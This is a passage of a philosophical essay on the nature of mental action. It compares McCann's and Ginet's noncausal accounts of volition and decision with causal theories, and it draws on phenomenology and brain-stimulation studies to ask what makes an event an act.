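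One of Mele's own examples shows the difference between the two accounts more clearly. A minute before noon, Al decides to toss a coin at noon, and he does not reopen the question. But at noon he decides to hold on to the coin. He had no intention at that point to decide what to do, because he thought the matter was settled. McCann can say that Al's new decision is intentional like any other, whereas the case is impossible if deciding always requires a prior intention to decide. One may well doubt that the case is possible, since it is hard to see what Al is deciding unless he becomes unsettled at least for an instant. The example therefore supports McCann's view only if people can decide questions that are not open for them.

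Unlike Mele's account, McCann's covers the whole of what the man with the car decides, because the man means to decide to sell, not just to make some decision. The weakness of McCann's account is that it does not further explain how the man does this.

### Spontaneity

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McCann thinks a person's exercise of active control has two aspects. A basic action is intrinsically intentional, and it is also a spontaneous, creative undertaking on the person's part. An action can be spontaneous in this sense and still follow deliberation. A woman who accepts a job after a month of careful thought acts as spontaneously as one who accepts it on the spot. Her thinking presents the job as an option, but she still has to decide to accept it.

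McCann finds this step even in people who seem to have no choice. Van Inwagen's example was Nightingale, a character in C. P. Snow's novel *The Masters*, who longs for election to the Royal Society and lunges for the telephone when it rings on election day. Van Inwagen argued that Nightingale could not have done otherwise, because nothing in him inclined him to let it ring. In his 1997 essay, McCann suggests that a desire this strong may hide the value of every other course of action without making the person passive. Moving from considering an option to adopting it is "still an active step". An alcoholic who takes a drink may see no point in doing anything else, but he still decides to take it.

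Some philosophers deny that there is any such step. Shepherd quotes Galen Strawson's description of most decisions as a "distinctively rational reflex" that some people experience as action. Wayne Wu similarly suggests that people control their deliberation and that the decision is just its automatic end. McCann replies that even under compulsion, we don't experience deciding as something that happens to us. But Strawson already accepts that people experience their decisions as actions, and he thinks they are mistaken. McCann's appeal to experience can't refute him without some reason to trust that experience.

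McCann calls spontaneity *sui generis*, meaning that it belongs to no wider kind, and "incapable of being reduced to anything else". The obvious reductions seem to fail on his terms. He cannot identify spontaneity with having the right mental causes, because he thinks a decision could have none. Nor can he identify it with merely lacking a cause, because a radioactive atom may decay at a particular moment without anything determining that it will, and the atom does not undertake anything.

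McCann argues in "Agency, Control, and Causation" that agent causation, which would make the person as such the source of her decision, cannot account for the existence of a free decision. He adds that causation by events cannot account for the existence of determined events either. On this view, asking why a free decision exists is part of the same problem as asking why the world exists, so an uncaused decision is no more mysterious than a stone's rolling down a hill.

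This comparison makes the lack of a cause seem less of a defect, but it doesn't answer the causal theorist's main complaint. Davidson and Mele use causation to say which events are a person's acts, not to explain why there are any events at all. Even if McCann is right about stones, he offers no analysis of what distinguishes a spontaneous decision from a mental event that merely occurs. Perhaps none is possible, since every theory has to treat something as basic. But a critic will want to know why spontaneity should be basic, and whether spontaneity and intentionality together are enough for control.

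The 1997 essay also suggests that spontaneity may exclude causes. McCann writes that if people have free will of the kind determinism would rule out, this ought to be because something intrinsic to willing prevents anything from causing it. He finds it implausible that willing is determined on some occasions and not on others, and compares willing with the behaviour of subatomic particles. If physicists concluded that some of this behaviour was indeterminate by nature, it would make no sense for them to look for ways to control it. Ginet's actish quality, by contrast, is compatible with any causal history.

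### Forming an intention and carrying it out

McCann distinguishes deciding, in which a person forms an intention and so acquires what he calls a practical commitment, from willing, in which she carries the intention out. A woman who decides in March to swim across a lake in August needs no further decision, but she has not yet willed any of the strokes.

The division is less neat in everyday life, because people do so much without deciding to. McCann traces most of this behaviour to standing intentions, which are habits, policies and plans. A man who always answers his telephone does not decide to do so each time it rings. But his policy can't specify every detail of how he answers, since he may be marking essays or holding a baby. McCann calls filling in those details "a job for the will".

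A woman may intend to drive to work by her usual route without having settled whether to slow down for a slippery curve, or whether to change lanes before or after a passing lorry. She settles these things as they come up, often so quickly that she can't remember them later. McCann says that she can form the necessary intentions by volition alone, with no separate decision. In willing to brake, she comes to intend to brake. Willing must therefore be intentional by its own nature too, since in these cases she has no prior intention to brake that could make it so.

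McCann, whose 1998 book argues for a noncausal relation between intention and action, holds that when someone has a prior intention, it guides her volition through its content. The intention presents an objective, and the woman who wills the exertion adopts it and acts for its sake. McCann rejects the causal theorist's view that the intention guides her action by causing and sustaining it. Duncan points out that we do not ordinarily use causal language about such cases, since we say that she carried out her plan rather than that her plan set her arm in motion.

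A musical score illustrates roughly what McCann has in mind. It guides a pianist by specifying which notes to play, but it does not make her play them. She can follow it, depart from it or stop. Similarly, the swimmer's plan specifies the far shore as her goal without making her start swimming. She might arrive at the lake in August with her intention unchanged and still have to will the first stroke.

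The comparison also gives causal theorists an objection. If the score had contained different notes, the pianist would have played differently, and the natural explanation is that light from the page affected her eyes and brain. If the swimmer had intended to cross a different lake, she would have willed different strokes, which also seems to call for a causal explanation. McCann can accept that the volition depends on the intention while denying that the intention produces it. He holds that people decide and will for reasons without being caused to do so by those reasons, but this claim needs its own defence. The ordinary language Duncan points to can't settle the matter, because "carrying out a plan" is compatible with a causal process that people don't mention.

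### How McCann's mark differs from Ginet's

McCann holds that a person who wills an exertion also intends it, which Ginet called a minor difference between their views. McCann can hold this even for someone who is sure that her arm is paralysed, because he thinks people can intend things they don't think they can do. In Duncan's example, Booth believes that the guards will make it impossible to shoot Lincoln, but he tries anyway and succeeds. McCann holds that Booth shot Lincoln intentionally.

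Ginet and McCann disagree more deeply about what makes willing an act. Ginet thinks it is the actish quality, while McCann thinks the person must mean to will as she does and must will spontaneously. McCann uses the experience of deciding as evidence that deciding is active, but he does not define activity by that experience. Suppose a woman could decide on purpose to take a job without any sense of making the decision happen. Ginet would have to say that her deciding was not an act, but McCann could still say that it was, provided that her spontaneity did not consist in how the decision felt.

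## Whether there is a distinct experience of acting

McCann's account could be true even if there were no special experience of acting, but Ginet's could not. Ginet also calls the actish quality an "I-directly-make-it-happen phenomenal quality" (quoted in Shepherd's *The experience of acting and the structure of consciousness*). On Ginet's account, willing to push a door, deciding to sell a car and silently saying "Shucks!" must all have this quality. It also can't consist of other experiences. If willing to push were only a sensation in the arm plus a thought about the door, people could experience everything in it while doing nothing.

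### Oneself as the source

Horgan, in *Causal Compatibilism about Agentive Phenomenology*, summarises an argument that he developed with John Tienson and George Graham. Suppose a woman raises her right hand and clenches it into a fist. She sees and feels the hand move, but Horgan thinks her experience contains more. He contrasts it with two other experiences. In one, she wishes that her hand would rise and close, and it happens to do so. In the other, she also notices her wish causing the movement, as she might see one billiard ball set another rolling. Either experience would be very strange, even though the hand would do what she wanted. Horgan concludes that she ordinarily experiences the movement as coming from herself.

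He adds that people experience their actions as purposeful, even when they take out their keys without thinking about it, and as free, even when they hand a wallet to an armed robber. Ginet's criterion doesn't need either addition, and Ginet would be unwise to require a sense of purpose, since he thinks people sometimes act for no reason.

Horgan and Ginet both rely on contrast cases. These can show that two experiences differ, since readers can often try both for themselves, but they are less good at showing what the difference is. The man who says "Shucks!" to himself over a broken egg is not surprised by the word and knows why he said it. When the word drifts through his mind at the bus stop, he may be slightly surprised. A sceptic could say that the two experiences differ only in ordinary ways like these.

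### Attempts to reduce the experience

One proposal identifies the experience of acting with sensations of one's body moving. Bayne (2008) objects in *The Phenomenology of Agency* that a muscle spasm produces such sensations without any sense of acting. The proposal also does not fit mental acts well, because people don't experience deliberating as a movement inside the head.

Uriah Kriegel has considered a more careful version, on which the experience of clenching a fist has three parts: feeling the parts of the hand touch, feeling the muscles contract, and seeing or judging that one caused the fist to clench. Shepherd (2016), in *Kriegel on the Phenomenology of Action*, reports Kriegel's reply that these experiences come too late, because one experiences the doing while the muscles contract or just before. William James suggested instead that one imagines in advance how the movement will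 feel. Kriegel answers that this imagining comes too early, and that one also experiences making the movement follow.

The argument from timing is not very strong, since few people can date their experiences to a fraction of a second, and an opponent could combine the earlier imagery with the later sensations. A better objection to James is that people can anticipate a movement without making it. Someone about to sneeze may know exactly how the sneeze will feel.

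Brain stimulation provides evidence that depends less on philosophers' introspection. Shepherd describes a study in which researchers stimulated an area close to the motor cortex. Participants felt as though their bodies were about to move, and under stronger stimulation their bodies did move, but they had no experience of moving them. Other researchers stimulated part of the parietal lobe that neuroscientists associate with planning actions. Their participants reported a will to move and, under stronger stimulation, an experience of actively moving, although their bodies stayed still. The experience of moving one's body therefore can't consist of feedback from the movement, but it might consist of vivid imagery, which the stimulation could have produced.

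One might also identify the experience of acting with a judgement that one is acting. Bayne replies that the experience, like a visual illusion, can conflict with what a person believes. Some brain injuries leave people with an "anarchic hand", which they describe as having a will of its own and which may take food from a neighbour's plate. People with another disorder, utilization behaviour, also can't stop themselves from responding to objects around them, and may put on several pairs of sunglasses, but they don't disown what they do. One patient had an anarchic left hand and utilization behaviour in his right, and only the left hand troubled him. Bayne thinks that someone could convince such a patient that both hands' movements were his actions, or that neither hand's were, without changing how the movements felt to him. This is plausible, but Bayne is imagining the result, and he admits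 that detailed descriptions of these patients' experiences are hard to find.

A reductionist who explains the experience of acting as a mixture of anticipation, sensation and judgement is harder to refute than one who appeals to only one of them. However, the reductionist has the fewest of these to appeal to in Ginet's favourite cases, such as silently saying "Shucks!" Saying the word silently need not involve any noticeable bodily sensation, and imagining it in advance would already be having it in mind. The reductionist would have to explain the difference between saying the word and having it come to mind unbidden by the person's judgement that he said it, or by his lack of surprise. But people are often unsurprised by unbidden thoughts, such as the next line of a song they have been hearing all day.

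Some people say they look for an experience of acting and find none. Bayne suggests that they may be overlooking it, because it usually stays at the margins of consciousness. He also suggests that people may differ in their experience of acting, as they do in how vividly they form mental images. Ginet can accept the first explanation but not the second, because his criterion implies that anyone who lacks the experience never acts.

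### Whether all acts feel alike

Contrast cases pair each act with something similar that merely happens. They don't show that deciding differs from its passive counterpart in the same way that willing does, but Ginet's account needs the same quality in both.

Kriegel (2013), in *Understanding conative phenomenology*, builds his account on the work of the French philosopher Paul Ricoeur. Kriegel imagines Aristide, who wants to lose weight, deciding to throw out some leftover chocolate cake. In deciding, Aristide feels ready to act and slightly tense, and trying to throw out the cake relieves the tension. Kriegel therefore treats deciding and trying as two components of one experience, which he calls "deciding-cum-trying". He makes the second component trying rather than acting because throwing out a cake includes bodily movements, which can't be part of an experience. People normally experience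 themselves as acting, not merely trying. Kriegel's explanation is that every trying seems successful to the person, just as every visual experience, even a hallucination, seems to be a case of seeing.

Shepherd agrees that the experience of acting does not reduce to perception or thought, but he describes it differently. A woman who decides in March to swim across a lake in August need not feel that her decision is incomplete until she tries to swim. In Shepherd's view, when she decides, she already experiences herself doing something: committing herself to a plan. He also rejects Kriegel's claim that trying presents what one is trying to do as right. He thinks a person who tries to do something simply experiences herself as carrying out her plan.

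Shepherd's description is more useful to Ginet, because if deciding and trying both feel like doing something, they may share a single quality. Kriegel describes deciding in terms of readiness and trying in terms of effort against resistance, but silently saying "Shucks!" meets hardly any resistance. Kriegel holds that trying always involves some effort, however slight. When the effort is this slight, though, it is hard to know whether one is noticing it or assuming it must be there.

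Shepherd also questions how Ginet divides the experience of bodily action. For Ginet, a woman pushing a door has a volition and, alongside it, a perception of her arm exerting force. Shepherd's example is kicking in one direction while moving an arm in another and turning the head, which seems to him like one event rather than an attempt accompanied by sensations. He compares it with an experiment in which people recognised a musical metre from beats partly heard and partly felt on the skin, although neither sense alone gave them enough information. Experiences of trying and of moving may combine similarly.

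If they do, the woman may be unable to pick out her volition within the experience of pushing. Ginet could reply that the volition can still occur alone, as in paralysis. The criterion would also still apply to silent speech, which involves no perceived movement to combine with the act.

### Strawson's report of passive thinking

Galen Strawson accepts that some mental events feel active, but he finds few of them in his own experience. He defended this position in *Mental ballistics* (2003), and *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli 2017) collects the passages in which he describes what thinking is like. Some concern thoughts that nobody would call actions, as when Strawson wants coffee and finds himself wondering where the filter papers are. Others concern deliberate thinking, in which only setting his mind to the problem feels active. He says the same about imagination. He can choose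 to imagine a spangled pink elephant, but then he has to wait for the image to arrive.

Strawson's report doesn't challenge Ginet's volitions, because Strawson counts willing as active, but it casts doubt on whether decisions and silent speech are active. Strawson could say that the man with the broken egg readies himself to exclaim and that "Shucks!" then just comes to him. If so, only the readying has the actish quality. Ginet could keep his criterion and conclude that people perform fewer mental acts than he thought, but he would lose the examples that made the criterion attractive.

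Seli accepts that Strawson's thinking feels passive to him, but suggests that Strawson's beliefs make it feel that way. Someone who thinks that his thoughts are delivered by unconscious processes that are not part of him, and that he does not control what they deliver, may well come to feel like a spectator. Strawson's experience would then give his theory no independent support.

Seli cites experiments in which beliefs seem to alter how much people feel in control. Wegner and Wheatley had a participant and the experimenters' confederate move a cursor together around a screen full of objects. The confederate sometimes forced it to stop on a particular object. Participants rated these stops as more intended when they had heard the object's name a second or a few seconds beforehand than when they had heard it thirty seconds beforehand. Lynn and colleagues studied how people perceive the time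 between a voluntary action and its effect. People normally perceive the two as closer together than they are, which psychologists treat as an indirect sign of a sense of control. Participants did so less after reading essays arguing against free will.

These experiments involved bodily actions, and they show at most that beliefs can influence the experience, not that they did so in Strawson's case. Seli's explanation also applies to Ginet, since a philosopher who believes that every mental act has an actish quality may find one in whatever mental act he examines. Reports from people with no theory to defend would be better evidence. Seli proposes that silent speech and forming mental images typically feel fully active, while conclusions reached by reasoning feel partly active, but he doesn't base this classification on a survey. If he is right about reasoning, Ginet faces a further difficulty,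 because a quality that comes in degrees does not fit neatly with a criterion that classifies each event as either an act or not.

### Whether the experience is accurate

Bayne distinguishes two ways the experience of acting could mislead. A superficial error occurs when something goes wrong on a particular occasion, as with Landry's patient. A deep error would occur even when everything was working normally. On Ginet's view, an experience that literally presented people as agent-causes of their volitions would involve a deep error.

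In *Agent Causation and the Phenomenology of Agency*, Clarke argues that people can experience themselves as causes without being under an illusion. Water can cause sugar to dissolve even if, strictly speaking, the cause is an event, such as the water's coming into contact with the sugar. Similarly, a woman may cause her arm to rise because events in her mind cause it to. She experiences herself as the cause, but not as a cause in addition to those events. Clarke finds it incredible that ordinary experience could draw such a fine metaphysical distinction.

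This is a good defence for a causal theorist but helps Ginet much less. On his account, a free volition may have no cause, not even an event in the person's mind. If the woman's experience literally presented her as causing such a volition, that experience would be false even on Clarke's undemanding reading. Ginet therefore still needs to read "as if I make it occur" as a metaphor. His position is close to one that Bayne mentions but has never seen anyone defend, that the experience of acting is a raw feel, which represents nothing and so can't be wrong.

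Horgan and Timmons (2022), in *Is Agentive Freedom a Secondary Quality?*, consider another way to accept the apparent illusion, modelled on colour. On the view of colour they favour, a ripe tomato's surface looks as though it has a simple redness of its own, but no surface has such a property. The judgement that the tomato is red is still true, because it means something more modest, such as that the tomato causes experiences of red in good light. On a parallel view of freedom, people would experience themselves as acting outside the ordinary course of causes, which nobody ever does. They would still often be right to judge that they acted freely, because that judgement doesn't imply that they acted outside the course of causes.

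Horgan and Timmons reject this model for freedom. They distinguish between not experiencing an act as caused and experiencing it as uncaused. Similarly, a person looking at a closed box doesn't see a coin inside, but she doesn't see that the box is empty either. They argue that introspection can't establish which of the two descriptions fits the experience of acting, and they give other reasons for thinking that people merely fail to experience their acts as caused. For instance, the causal processes that people experience are mostly like one billiard ball hitting another, and an act can seem unlike a collision without seeming to lie outside causation. They concede that their arguments from experience have much less force against philosophers who already think that freedom requires indeterminism, such as Ginet.

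Their conclusion nevertheless fits Ginet's claim that the actish quality does not show whether earlier events necessitated an act. Bayne lists Ginet among those who think people also experience themselves as free in a sense that determinism rules out. If people do, that part of their experience could be mistaken while the actish quality still marked the event as an act.

Strictly speaking, Ginet's criterion would survive even if the actish quality were an illusion. Ginet requires only that the event have this quality, and a volition could seem to be the woman's doing even if nothing corresponded to the appearance. But it would be odd if the difference between doing something and undergoing it depended on a mistake, and a critic could reasonably ask for a criterion that did not.

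Ginet therefore needs the experience to belong to the volition itself, though he can leave open whether it is accurate or even represents anything. Myrto Mylopoulos, in *A Cognitive Account of Agentive Awareness*, treats the awareness of acting as distinct from bodily and visual experience, which Ginet would welcome. But according to Shepherd, she holds that the experience consists of higher-order thoughts (thoughts about one's own mental states), and that these are based on one's intentions. If she is right, the woman at the door wills to push and also has a thought about what she is doing, and the feel belongs to that thought, so it can't be intrinsic to the willing.

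Shepherd defends a view closer to Ginet's, on which trying consists at least partly in the experience of trying. He infers from the stimulation studies that the brain activity underlying the experience is part of the activity that directs the movement. The studies fit this view, but they don't rule out that the experience is a separate awareness that stimulating the same region also produces.

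## Whether an event's intrinsic character is enough to make it an act

Shepherd suspects that the experience of trying belongs to the brain activity that directs a movement. If he is right, a surgeon with a precise enough electrode could in principle produce the activity and the experience together. Suppose a woman is lying awake during brain surgery, with no wish or plan to move. When the surgeon presses a switch, the woman at once wills to push with her right arm, and it seems to her that she is making the push happen, just as it does when she opens a heavy door.

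Randolph Clarke and Justin Capes, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, use a case like this against both Ginet and McCann. They doubt that an event can be someone's act just because it seems to her to be one. If a surgeon produced the event in a person who had no relevant desire or intention, they think it "would hardly seem to be an exercise of the subject's agency". Appealing to intrinsic intentionality instead of the actish feel doesn't help, in their view, because stimulation could presumably produce both. They would deny that the woman was exercising her agency even if she meant to will exactly as she does.

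Ginet can't reply that the case is impossible, because he grants in *On Action* that direct stimulation of the brain could produce an event with the actish quality, even in someone with no matching desire or intention. So he has to say what the woman has done.

### What the woman has done

On Ginet's criterion she has acted, because he takes the actish quality to be enough to make an event an act. If her arm knocks over a tray of instruments, she has knocked over the tray. But if the current made her willing inevitable, she did not knock it over freely, and nobody should blame her for it.

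Some of the objection's appeal may come from judgments that Ginet can accept. Someone who hears the story is likely to think that the surgeon is responsible, that the woman had no reason to push and that she couldn't help it. Ginet and his critics disagree only about whether she did anything at all, and people's intuitions about that are much less firm than their intuitions about blame.

The electrode itself can't make the difference for a causal theorist. Suppose the surgeon had produced an intention to push, and this intention had then caused, in the right way, the woman's arm to push. The causal theory seems to count that as an action, although the surgeon started it. It would be a little strange if moving the electrode one step back in the causal chain turned something she merely underwent into an action. A causal theorist could answer that the extra step matters because an intention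 can conflict with her other attitudes, and she may drop it. This answer is reasonable for an intention to push in a minute's time, but less convincing for an intention to push now, which leaves her no time to reconsider.

The causal theorist, then, thinks the causes lack a suitable desire or intention. Ginet already denies that action requires one, and for him the woman's case adds only an unusual cause to his leg-crossing example. Anyone unconvinced by that example will find the woman's case even less convincing.

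A weaker current raises a separate problem, about freedom. Suppose it gave her willing a 90 per cent chance of occurring. Nothing would then have necessitated her willing, yet it seems wrong to say that the surgeon left the matter up to her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ginet later argued that if earlier events cause an action, even without necessitating it, then whether it happens is a matter of luck and not up to the agent. This argument gives the right result for the weaker current, but it also implies that a person's own desires can't help to cause her free acts.

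Clarke and Capes doubt that seeming to oneself to act guarantees that one is acting. Ginet needs this guarantee for simple mental acts, so he needs acting to be like pain. A man who seems to himself to be in pain is in pain, and no discovery about his nerves could show otherwise. (Ginet doesn't need the guarantee for pushing a door, which also requires that an arm really exert force.) Clarke and Capes think acting is more like seeing, where a man who seems to see an oasis may be looking at sand. They think this because to act is to exercise control, and a person could seem to have control that she lacks.

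### What electrodes have produced so far

Surgeons stimulate the brains of awake patients to find out which tissue they can safely remove, so the thought experiment can be compared with real cases. Stimulation might produce a movement, an urge to move, a belief that one has moved, or a volition, but only a volition would match the imagined case. An urge is a kind of wanting rather than willing, and a belief that one has moved can arise afterwards and be false. A volition would have to seem to the patient, as it occurred, to be something she was making happen.

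In *Functional Organization of Human Supplementary Motor Cortex Studied by Electrical Stimulation*, Fried, Katz and colleagues (1991) tested 13 patients with epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had placed strips of electrodes on the inner surfaces of the patients' brains, covering the supplementary motor area, which is thought to help prepare movements. Over several days, the researchers passed current between neighbouring electrodes for up to five seconds at a time while the patient named pictures on cards. They raised the current in steps of 0.5 or 1 milliamp, up to 10 milliamps.

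Stimulation at 299 sites produced a response at 129. At 81 sites the patient visibly moved. At 15 sites, in four patients, the patient reported an urge to move or a sense that a movement was about to happen. At six sites, in three patients, the patient felt a movement that did not occur. One said, "I feel my arm is moving."

The study produced movements, urges and, at a few sites, a false impression of moving. None of the reports clearly describes a volition. Someone whose arm a doctor was lifting could also say "I feel my arm is moving", and this report fits the perceptual part of Ginet's analysis better than the part he identifies with willing. The urges also sometimes differed from the movements that a stronger current produced. At one site, 4 milliamps gave a patient an urge to move the right leg inward, but 5 milliamps rotated the right shoulder. If the weaker current had produced an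 early stage of willing to move the leg, one would expect the stronger current to complete it. More often, the movement involved the same limb as the urge, though not always the same part of it.

Yong (2009), in *Electrical stimulation produces feelings of free will*, writes that the urges seemed irrepressible to Fried's patients, and beyond their own will. That is close to the opposite of the actish quality, since an irresistible urge comes over a person. Such reports also seem uncommon. Trevisi, Eickhoff and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic electrical stimulation mapping of human medial frontal cortex*, reviewed 452 stimulations in 38 patients with epilepsy and found an urge without a movement in only two.

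Stimulation of the parietal lobe has yielded more suggestive reports. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues (2009), in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans*, stimulated the brains of seven patients who were having tumours removed under local anaesthetic. Stimulating the right inferior parietal region gave patients a strong intention and desire to move the left hand, arm or foot. Stimulating the left gave them an intention to move their lips and talk. When the researchers increased the current, patients believed they had made the movements, although recordings from their muscles showed no activity.

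The researchers also stimulated the premotor cortex, a frontal area involved in controlling movement, and found the reverse. Patients moved their mouths and limbs but firmly denied having done so. Yong reports that one man flexed his left wrist, fingers and elbow and rotated his forearm, but said no when the surgeons asked whether he had felt anything. Neither Ginet nor McCann would call this movement an action, since the man willed nothing, and causal theorists would agree, since he intended nothing.

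At low currents, the parietal patients reported desires to move. When asked whether he had moved, a 76-year-old man answered, "No. I had a desire to roll my tongue in my mouth" (quoted in Discover's *Found*). All the patients who had such experiences used words such as "will", "desire" and "wanting to" without prompting. These desires seemed more like the patients' own than the urges in Fried's study, but a desire to roll one's tongue is not a volition to roll it, and the man knew that he had not moved.

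The reports at higher currents come closest to the thought experiment. According to Discover, a 42-year-old man said, "My hand, my hand moved." People usually say this when a hand has moved by itself, so it is weak evidence that he experienced himself as moving it. Another patient, who had first felt a desire to lick his lips, said after a stronger current, "I moved my mouth. I talked. What did I say?" He was claiming to have acted. But a man who says "Shucks!" to himself seems to decide which word he says, and this patient had no idea what he had said. Perhaps he willed some exertion of his mouth and forgot the details at once. It seems at least as likely that the current made him believe he had talked, without any act of talking.

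*Direct electrical stimulation of the premotor cortex shuts down awareness* describes patients who believed they were moving although the stimulation had not created an impulse to move. They were performing a requested hand movement when stimulation of the premotor cortex stopped the hand completely. In eight of nine trials, they reported that they were still making the movement correctly. When the researchers stopped the hand by stimulating the neighbouring sensory cortex, patients noticed every time. Ginet could say that the premotor patients went on willing, like someone whose arm has unexpectedly become paralysed. But they had agreed to make the movement, so this is not a case of willing without a prior intention.

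These results are easy to overstate because neuroscientists use "intention" broadly. Gilron, Simon and Mukamel, in *Neural correlates of intention*, use the word for any reported feeling of wanting to perform an action, including the urges in Fried's study and the desires that Desmurget's patients described. Liljenström (2021), in *Consciousness, decision making, and volition*, defines conscious will as the conscious intention to act. Stimulation may well have produced intention or will in these senses, but it has not clearly produced what Ginet means by a volition. In the parietal studies, it also produced a desire, which the thought experiment rules out.

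The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Free will and brain stimulation* quotes Mark Balaguer comparing a similar study to thought experiments in which aliens manipulate people's decisions. He replies that even if aliens could do this, our decisions might still be free when no aliens were around. His reply concerns freedom. The comparison also would not fit Desmurget's study well, since none of the patients reported deciding anything.

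Even if stimulation clearly produced a volition, that would not settle the dispute between Ginet and his critics, because they already agree about what the woman on the operating table would experience. It would be a bigger problem for McCann, who suggested in 1997 that willing by its nature cannot be caused.

### Control without causing

The operating-table case is one version of a more general objection. Acting, even unfreely, seems to involve active control over what one does. Most philosophers who try to explain this control appeal to causation. A woman controls whether a door opens because she can cause it to open, and she controls her pushing because her desires and intentions cause it. Ginet and McCann say that volitions and decisions need no such causes. Their critics reply that an uncaused event in someone's mind may be no more under her control than a sudden twinge in her knee.

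Ginet answers that there are two ways to make something happen. The woman can make the door open only by doing something that causes it to open, because the door's opening is not her action. But in a passage that The Information Philosopher quotes, Ginet says that he makes his own free simple acts occur "not by causing them, but simply by being their subject".

Being the subject of an event can't be enough, since the woman is also the subject of her twinges. Ginet must mean being the subject of an act, and on his view a simple mental event is an act because of its actish quality. The woman therefore controls her willing if it seems to be her doing and nothing else settled that it would happen. A critic will say that this leaves out the control, because the actish quality makes it only *as if* she settled the matter, and the lack of a necessitating cause shows only that nothing else did.

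Timothy O'Connor, a defender of agent causation, objects to Ginet that a volition is not under a person's control just because nothing else causes it. If the volition could have failed to occur and nothing made the difference, then the person did not make the difference either. O'Connor concludes that she must bring it about herself, as its agent-cause.

Ginet thinks this objection assumes that a person can determine only what she causes, which he denies. The assumption is true of whether a door opens, but he sees no reason to extend it to a person's own mental acts. On his view, the woman's determining whether she wills to push is just her freely willing it or freely not willing it.

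O'Connor's own theory makes this reply harder to dismiss. If a woman causes her intention, one can ask what gives her control over her causing it. O'Connor says that her causing the intention is already an exercise of control. He does not posit a further act by which she causes that causing, since this would start a regress. Ginet says that a volition needs no further control behind it either, and he can ask why he may not defend this in the same way.

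O'Connor nevertheless seems to end his explanation at a better point, because producing something is at least the kind of thing people ordinarily mean by control. Ginet ends his with an event that seems to the person as if she produced it, and adds that she did not cause it. He avoids a kind of causation that many philosophers find obscure, but he says less about what her control consists in.

O'Connor can say that the woman on the operating table did not act, because the surgeon caused her volition and she did not, whereas Ginet has to say that she acted. But if the current necessitated her willing, Ginet's account of how people control their free acts does not apply to it, so he has not shown that she controlled it at all. Clarke and Capes would take this as a reason to deny that she acted. Ginet can keep his verdict only if an event can be an act without the person controlling it, or if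 he can describe some lesser control that she had.

### Control over what one decides

McCann faces the objection in a different form, because he says more than Ginet about what a person intends in deciding. He holds that someone who decides intends to decide exactly as she does. Shepherd argues that this intention can't explain her control over what she decides.

His reason rests on his account of control, on which a person controls her behaviour if she has abilities that let her bring it into line with her intentions. This requires an intention that her behaviour could fail to match. In McCann's account of deciding, the intention to decide on a particular option comes with the decision itself, so the two are guaranteed to match, and the person's abilities play no part in bringing them into line.

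Shepherd's example is Harry Truman's choice in 1945 between dropping atomic bombs on Japan and sending American troops to invade. While Truman was considering the question, he did not yet intend to decide on the bombs. If McCann is right, Truman intended that very decision when he made it, so he did not make it by accident. But this does not explain how he controlled which of the two options he decided on.

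Shepherd explains this control by appealing to skill in deliberating and to the role of attention in deciding. Whether or not the explanation succeeds, it distinguishes an ordinary decision from a stimulated one. If an electrode had made Truman decide on an invasion before he had considered it, he would have used no deliberative skill. McCann would have to find the difference in the decision itself. If both decisions were intrinsically intentional, he could appeal only to spontaneity, which he regards as irreducible.

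Shepherd also warns that without an account of control, the view that decisions are actions may rest on little more than disputed claims about experience or prior beliefs about free will. This is a fair worry about McCann, whose main evidence that deciding is active is that nobody experiences it as something that happens to them. The patient who sincerely but wrongly believed that he had talked gives some reason not to rely on such evidence alone.

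One response is to deny that control can be explained in the way Shepherd wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Pink and David Palmer, who also defend noncausal theories, take the exercise of active control to be fundamental. On this view, control can't be explained in terms of anything else, just as causation may not be explainable in noncausal terms. Causal theorists usually treat causation as basic, so they can't object to Pink and Palmer's view merely because it treats something as basic.

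Someone who treats control as basic can also reply directly to the case of the surgeon. They can say that stimulation might reproduce everything about an ordinary volition except the exercise of control, and that without control the woman has not acted. McCann could make the same reply about spontaneity, but Ginet could not, because he holds that the actish feel is enough to make an event an act and grants that stimulation could produce it.

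But if control is something beyond how an event feels, what it is about and what caused it, it is hard to know when control is present. Suppose two women will to push and have identical experiences, but only one exercises control. Neither could tell from her experience whether she was the one exercising it. A causal theorist would at least know to look for the difference in the causes, whereas a defender of basic control can only say that one woman has control and the other lacks it.

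### God and the neuroscientist

In *Creation and the Sovereignty of God* (2012), McCann argues that God's creative will accounts for everything that exists, including every human decision. When a man decides to sell his car, God wills that decision, but McCann holds that it is still the man's own and that he makes it freely. This view fits McCann's earlier argument that neither agent causation nor causation by events can account for the existence of a decision. If God can will a decision that is still the man's own, then a decision doesn't fail to be a person's act merely because its existence depends on another will. McCann therefore needs to explain why a decision that depends on a neuroscientist's will would be any less the person's act than one that depends on God's.

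McCann's explanation is that God creates the man's deciding itself, rather than acting on the man through a command or any other event that causes him to decide. He compares God's relation to human beings to a novelist's relation to her characters. A novelist who writes that a character decides to marry does not enter the story and force him to propose. Within the story, his decision need not have a cause, and it is as much his own as any other character's decision is. But the neuroscientist is in the same story as the patient, and the current she sends through his brain causes whatever happens next.

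This difference is real, and it may be enough to reconcile divine creation with freedom, if freedom requires only that nothing in the world determine a decision. It is less clear that it helps explain what makes a decision an act. Whether a decision came from God's creative will or from a current in the brain is a fact about its origin, not an intrinsic feature of it. If the two decisions are intrinsically alike, McCann must count both as acts or neither.

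A decision stimulated by the neuroscientist might fit with nothing else in the man's life. God, as McCann conceives of him, also creates the man's character, his worries about repair bills and his weeks of hesitation, and the decision to sell fits with these. This difference may be what troubles people most about the surgeon and her switch. But fitting in with the rest of a person's mind is not an intrinsic feature of a decision, and McCann has said that a professor could decide to tell a lie that he had no motive to tell.

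McCann could accept that the stimulated decision is an act and say that the neuroscientist takes away only the patient's freedom. He would then share Ginet's position and have to give up his suggestion that nothing can cause an act of will. Or he could keep that suggestion and deny that the neuroscientist can produce a decision. On this view, she could produce an urge, or a belief that one had decided, but nothing spontaneous. The experiments are compatible with this, since they have produced movements, urges, desires and mistaken beliefs but no clear act of will.

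To deny that stimulation could ever produce a decision, however, McCann has to make the strong claim that brain activity is never sufficient for deciding. Suppose the neuroscientist reproduced exactly the brain activity that occurs when the man decides to sell his car. If that activity were sufficient, she would have caused a decision. McCann therefore has to say what else is present in the ordinary case. It can't be just the absence of a cause in the world, because spontaneity would then depend on the decision's history, and he holds that spontaneity is intrinsic.

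## Whether someone can act without the experience of acting

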